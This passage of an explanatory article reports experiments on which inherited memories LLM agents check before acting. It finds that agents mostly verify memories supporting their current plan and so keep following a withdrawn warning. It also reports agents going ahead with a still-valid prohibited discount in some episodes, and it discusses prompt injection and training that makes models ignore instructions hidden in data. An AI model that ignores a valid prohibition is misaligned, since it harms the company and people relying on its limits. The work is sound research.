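Instructions borrowed from psychology raised average success from 42% to 56% among the models that reasoned before answering. One told the model to take a property of its last test and try the opposite. Another told it to look for two complementary rules at once. Results for the other models were mixed. Training also helped. After Qwen3-8B learned to imitate its own tests under the "opposites" instruction, it did better without the instruction at a different game, in which it had to find out which objects switch on a machine.

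A higher share of positive tests also strongly predicted failure in the 1,200 rule-discovery games of *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026). But agents in these games can run plenty of tests, with no penalty for testing or for wrong guesses along the way.

An agent about to act is often sensible to test its current plan. In the migration example, both valuable checks, on the backup and the running report, test premises of the plan to migrate. But an agent that tests only its current plan will miss a belief that rules out some other action, like the one about the cheapest protection system in Straub and colleagues' example.

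### Six memories and two checks

Nakayashiki built an experiment around such a belief. A language model plays the growth agent of a fictional software company. It inherits six one-line memories and can look up the source records behind two of them. According to one memory, a discount brought in 31% more new accounts, but renewals then fell by 12 points, and the discount should not be used again.

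On day 76 of the story, the agent names the memories it wants to check and the action it intends to take. On day 79, a competitor makes a second, deeper price cut. The agent must then choose one of five actions, including the discount, and can't check anything more.

In half of the episodes, a newer record has withdrawn the warning. The fall in renewals turned out to be an error in the analysis, and the company now approves discounts as a response to price competition, but the memory still contains the warning. An agent that checks the memory receives the old record, a notice that it has been replaced, and the newer record. Nakayashiki scores a decision as correct if it agrees with the current record, so the discount is the correct choice if the warning has been withdrawn, and otherwise any other action is correct.

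The main run used three Claude models and three versions of GPT-5.6. They checked the discount memory in 20.1% of episodes, while picking two memories at random would have included it 33.3% of the time. When Nakayashiki replaced the warning with neutral text, the models checked it in 66.9% of episodes. In a second run with new wording, the rates were 23.1% with the warning and 72.9% with neutral text.

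After the warning was withdrawn, the agents still followed it in 77.3% of episodes in the first run and 74.7% in the second. The figure was also 74.7% in a separate scenario about choosing a supplier. Almost all of these errors came from what the agents chose to check. In the first run, all 32 agents that looked up the discount memory chose the discount, compared with 2 of the 118 that didn't. The archive labelled the old record as superseded, which made the newer evidence hard to miss.

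The models differed widely. In the first run, Claude Opus 5 missed the withdrawn warning in all 25 episodes, while Claude Sonnet 5 missed it in 24% of its episodes. Sonnet 5 missed it 64% of the time in a later run of the same design, and Nakayashiki could not tell whether the provider had changed the model in between.

### What moving one check achieved

Nakayashiki then changed which records the agent received. The agent still named two memories, but the archive returned the record behind the discount memory and one of the agent's picks. Correct decisions after a withdrawal rose from 34 to 145 out of 150, a gain of 74 percentage points. The gain was 72.7 points in the run with new wording.

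The supplier scenario first showed a gain of 61.3 points, but its text mistakenly had the supply contract expire in three days, while the vendor the agent was supposed to choose had needed six weeks to get started. With the deadline corrected, the gain was 73.3 points. Ten other models, including Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.6, gained an average of 62 points. Grok 4.6 gained only 12, because it had usually checked the warning without help.

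An agent might also pay special attention to a record that arrives first and unrequested. To test this, Nakayashiki gave some agents an unrelated record in the same way. Correct decisions rose by 7.3 points, with a 95% interval that includes zero. In the same experiment, the record behind the warning raised them by 80.7 points.

These gains depend on knowledge that no real agent has. Nakayashiki had written the story, knew which memory was out of date and sent the check there, so the 74 points measure what a perfect choice could achieve with two checks. The intervention also had no downside, because only the warning could have been withdrawn in these runs. At a real company, the check that the agent gave up might have uncovered another outdated memory.

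### Why the warning goes unchecked

In one typical published episode, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned to add messages to the product that would prompt new customers to use it. It asked for the records behind two memories that supported this plan, one about such messages and one about a shorter sign-up process. In its written reasoning, it cited the harm done by discounts as an established fact.

A second set of experiments gives stronger evidence that checks follow the plan. In *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave agents a single check and a memory store that described two plans, A and B. One character marked which plan was active. Six models checked the discount memory in 88.0% of episodes when the discount plan was active and in 10.0% when the other plan was, a gap of 78 points. Nakayashiki repeated the experiment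 because the first analysis, which put the gap at 7.3 points, had overlooked that the labels A and B swapped plans in half of the episodes. The gap in the repeat was 81.7 points.

The pattern also held across a set of 72 scenarios written by language models. Claude Opus 5 used its only check on the memory behind the active plan in 88.5% of episodes and GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 49.0%, compared with 13.7% for a random choice.

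Agents seem to skip the discount warning more because it concerns an action they aren't planning than because it is a warning. In one version of the discount scenario, three of the six memories stated a constraint. Agents that could check only one memory chose the discount warning in 0.3% of episodes and one of the other two constraints in 76%.

Nakayashiki also varied the number of checks.

| Checks allowed, out of six memories | Episodes in which agents checked the discount warning | Random choice | Gain in correct decisions from forcing the check |
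|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 16.7% | Not tested |
| 2 | 17.0% | 33.3% | 76.7 points |
| 3 | 41.7% | 50.0% | 54.0 points |
| 4 | 88.7% | 66.7% | 10.7 points |

With four checks, the agents no longer neglect the warning. They apparently rank it third or fourth, behind the memories that support their plan, and check it if the budget is large enough. This is somewhat reassuring for an agent with few beliefs, but an agent with hundreds of memories will never be able to check two thirds of them.

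### Dates and a one-sentence rule

The simplest remedy would be to show the agent which memories have newer records. Nakayashiki added the date of the latest source record to every memory. Three of the six memories had a newer record, and only the discount memory's newer record contradicted what the agent had inherited.

The dates didn't measurably help. Agents checked the discount memory in 15.3% of episodes with the dates and 19.3% without them, a drop of 4 points (95% interval: an 11.3-point drop to a 3.3-point rise). With the dates, they checked the store's oldest memory more often. That memory also had a newer record, but the record only confirmed it. This may not have been a fair test of the dates, because the instructions offered agents the "original" record for each memory, and an agent that took this literally had no reason to expect newer information.

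A one-sentence rule worked much better. The rule was to prefer checking memories that state a limit or prohibition on one of the actions under consideration, and it didn't identify any particular memory. In the store with three constraints and two checks, agents checked the discount warning in 99.7% of episodes, up from 10.0%. When the warning had been withdrawn, correct decisions rose from 16 of 150 to all 150. This gain of 89.3 percentage points was about the same as when Nakayashiki forced the right check. The rule caused no detectable harm when the warning was still valid.

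A comparison rule told agents to prefer the memories that had been in the store longest, a crude version of the age-based schedules. The rule did not help with the discount warning, which was only the third oldest. Agents apparently still followed it, because when they had only one check they almost stopped looking up the other two constraints. Getting a model to follow a rule was easy in this store, so a rule's usefulness depended on whether it favoured the right kind of memory.

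The gain of 89.3 points makes the successful rule look better than it is, because an agent that checked two of the three constraints at random would reach the outdated one two-thirds of the time. A single check is a harder test, because random picking would succeed only a third of the time. With one check, the agents succeeded 43.7% of the time, and individual models ranged from 12% to 96%.

The rule selects memories to check by relevance, and in this memory store the outdated constraint happened to be relevant because it blocked the most tempting action. If the outdated memory had been an ordinary fact, such as a customer's address, the rule would have used both checks on constraints that were still in force.

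### A record's name or a reason

The software that manages an agent's memories could mark one memory for checking instead of giving the agent a general rule. In the second set of experiments, Nakayashiki compared two ways of writing such a mark in the store. One gave only the record's name, "memory_73", while the other gave a criterion, which was that the record could invalidate a direction the agent was not planning to take. Both marks had the same number of characters, and the agent had one check.

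With no mark, six models checked the intended memory in 1.7% of episodes on average. The name raised this to 56.2% and the criterion to 91.2%. The three GPT-5.6 models always followed both the name and the criterion, while Claude Opus 5 always followed the criterion but never the name.

On nine other models, the name reached 76.1% and the criterion 83.3%. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.0 to 14.4 points. Nakayashiki had decided beforehand to count the criterion as better only if the whole interval lay above zero, and the result narrowly missed that threshold. The advantage may be small outside the first six models, or it may depend on the choice of models.

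Writing both to be safe cancelled the effect of the criterion on some models. The table combines several runs of 20 to 40 episodes per model.

| Model | Name only | Criterion only | Criterion with the name after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15% | 100% | 3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 33% | 43% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 48% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |

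Given both the criterion and the name, Opus 5 went back to checking the memory behind its plan. Adding the neutral words "as stated" instead of the name didn't change the criterion's effect. Adding the name of a different memory also cancelled this effect, and Opus 5 didn't check that memory either.

Nakayashiki offers no explanation. One possibility is that an unexplained command in inherited text looks like an injected instruction, which an attacker hides in a document to take control of an agent. Developers train models to resist these. When an added line said that the operator had set the mark and that the agent should follow it, Opus 5 checked the intended memory in 25 of 25 episodes instead of 1, which would fit this explanation.

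A test on an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, gives this explanation a little more support. Nakayashiki attached a small add-on that trains the model to ignore instructions hidden in data, and increased its strength in steps. Without the add-on, the model chose the intended memory 21.7 points more often with the combined mark than with the criterion alone. At the add-on's normal strength, the difference was 5.1 points. A similar test on the larger Llama 3.3 70B found no clear change.

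Small changes of wording could matter as much as the choice between a name and a reason. Opus 5 followed the original criterion in all 40 episodes, but in only 7 of 40 when the sentence was reworded to include a direction "not currently in your plan". Fable 5 followed the reworded sentence every time. Results on the 72 generated scenarios were also mixed. Adding the name to the criterion lowered the result for Opus 5 by 41.3 points and for Fable 5.1 by 82.3, raised it for Haiku 4.5 by 75.0, and left it unchanged for GPT-6 Astra.

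Better-aimed checks didn't always lead to better decisions. Compared with no mark, the criterion raised Opus 5's correct decisions after a withdrawal by 100 points but lowered Fable 5.1's by 32. Fable 5.1 checked the discount memory in 12 of 25 episodes with no mark, but in only 2 of 25 with the criterion.

A company that wants to steer its agents in this way should therefore test the exact sentence on the exact model, and repeat the test when the model changes. Often it can avoid the problem by having software fetch the record and give it to the agent, if the software already has the record's name. A written criterion is more useful when the software can't identify which record matters. The experiments provide little evidence about that case, because the criterion picked out the intended memory in a single step.

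### Is the neglect a mistake?

All of these results come from one researcher, Nakayashiki, who fixed the designs and analyses before most of the runs, repeated the main result several times and published the errors. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be a fluke, but nobody else has reproduced it yet, and the main scenarios are short scripts in which Nakayashiki decided what was true.

They also don't show that the agents chose badly given what they knew. The instructions described the inherited memory as generally reliable. When the agents chose their checks, the second price cut had not happened. None of the agents facing a withdrawn warning was planning to offer the discount it warned against, so it was reasonable for them to leave the warning unchecked.

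Suppose that the discount is worth 100 more than the next best action if the warning no longer holds, and that a false memory behind the agent's own plan would cost it 100. Let s be the probability that the warning has been withdrawn, t the probability that the company will want the discount by the time it decides, and u the probability that the supporting memory is false. Then

value of checking the warning = 100 × s × t

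value of checking the supporting memory = 100 × u.

If s is 5%, t is 50% and u is 5%, these come to 2.5 and 5, so the agents' habit is right. If s is 20% instead, they come to 10 and 5, and the habit is wrong. In the episodes with a withdrawal, s and t were in effect both 100% and u was 0%, which is the best possible case for checking the warning.

The measured gain shrinks in the same way, because forcing the check hardly changed decisions when the warning was still valid. If only 5% of such warnings had been withdrawn, the 74-point gain would fall to about 4 points, minus whatever the agent's own check might have found.

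Agents checked the discount memory three times as often when it contained no warning. This may be reasonable, because a memory that reports a drawback already contains the bad news that a check would be most likely to reveal. When the memory omitted a warning that was still in the record, agents that chose their own checks went ahead with the prohibited discount in 21% of episodes in the first run and 23% in the second. Ignoring a valid prohibition is often more dangerous than following an outdated one, because it can lead to harm such as a deleted database, whereas the usual result of following an outdated prohibition is a missed opportunity.

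The timing of the checks also put the agents at a disadvantage. They had to use both on day 76, but the warning became important on day 79. A real agent could often save one check for when a remembered constraint is about to rule out an action that has become attractive. At that point t is close to 1, and the check is worth far more than it was three days earlier. Nobody has tested whether LLM agents would save and use a check this way.

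Whether the habit is a mistake in practice depends mostly on s and u, which have to be measured in the field. A company would need to record where each memory came from and, separately, any later event that cancelled it. *TRACE* (2026), a system for managing the memories of several cooperating agents, already treats the two separately, because a booking confirmation is still genuine after somebody cancels the booking.

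Records of agents' own checks would not be enough. Agents that seldom recheck constraints will seldom find outdated ones, so the logs would make constraints seem more reliable than they are. An auditor has to recheck a random sample of stored beliefs, regardless of which ones the agent checked. For each false belief, the auditor would estimate whether knowing the truth would have changed the agent's action and how much better the result would have been.

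The sample should distinguish kinds of constraint, because a holiday freeze on software releases lapses within days, while a legal prohibition may stand for decades. If constraints turned out to be outdated about as often as other memories but seldom blocked an action anyone wanted, the agents' habit would be close to the best use of two checks. If they often blocked the best action, the one-sentence rule would be worth adding, at least for constraints that lapse quickly.
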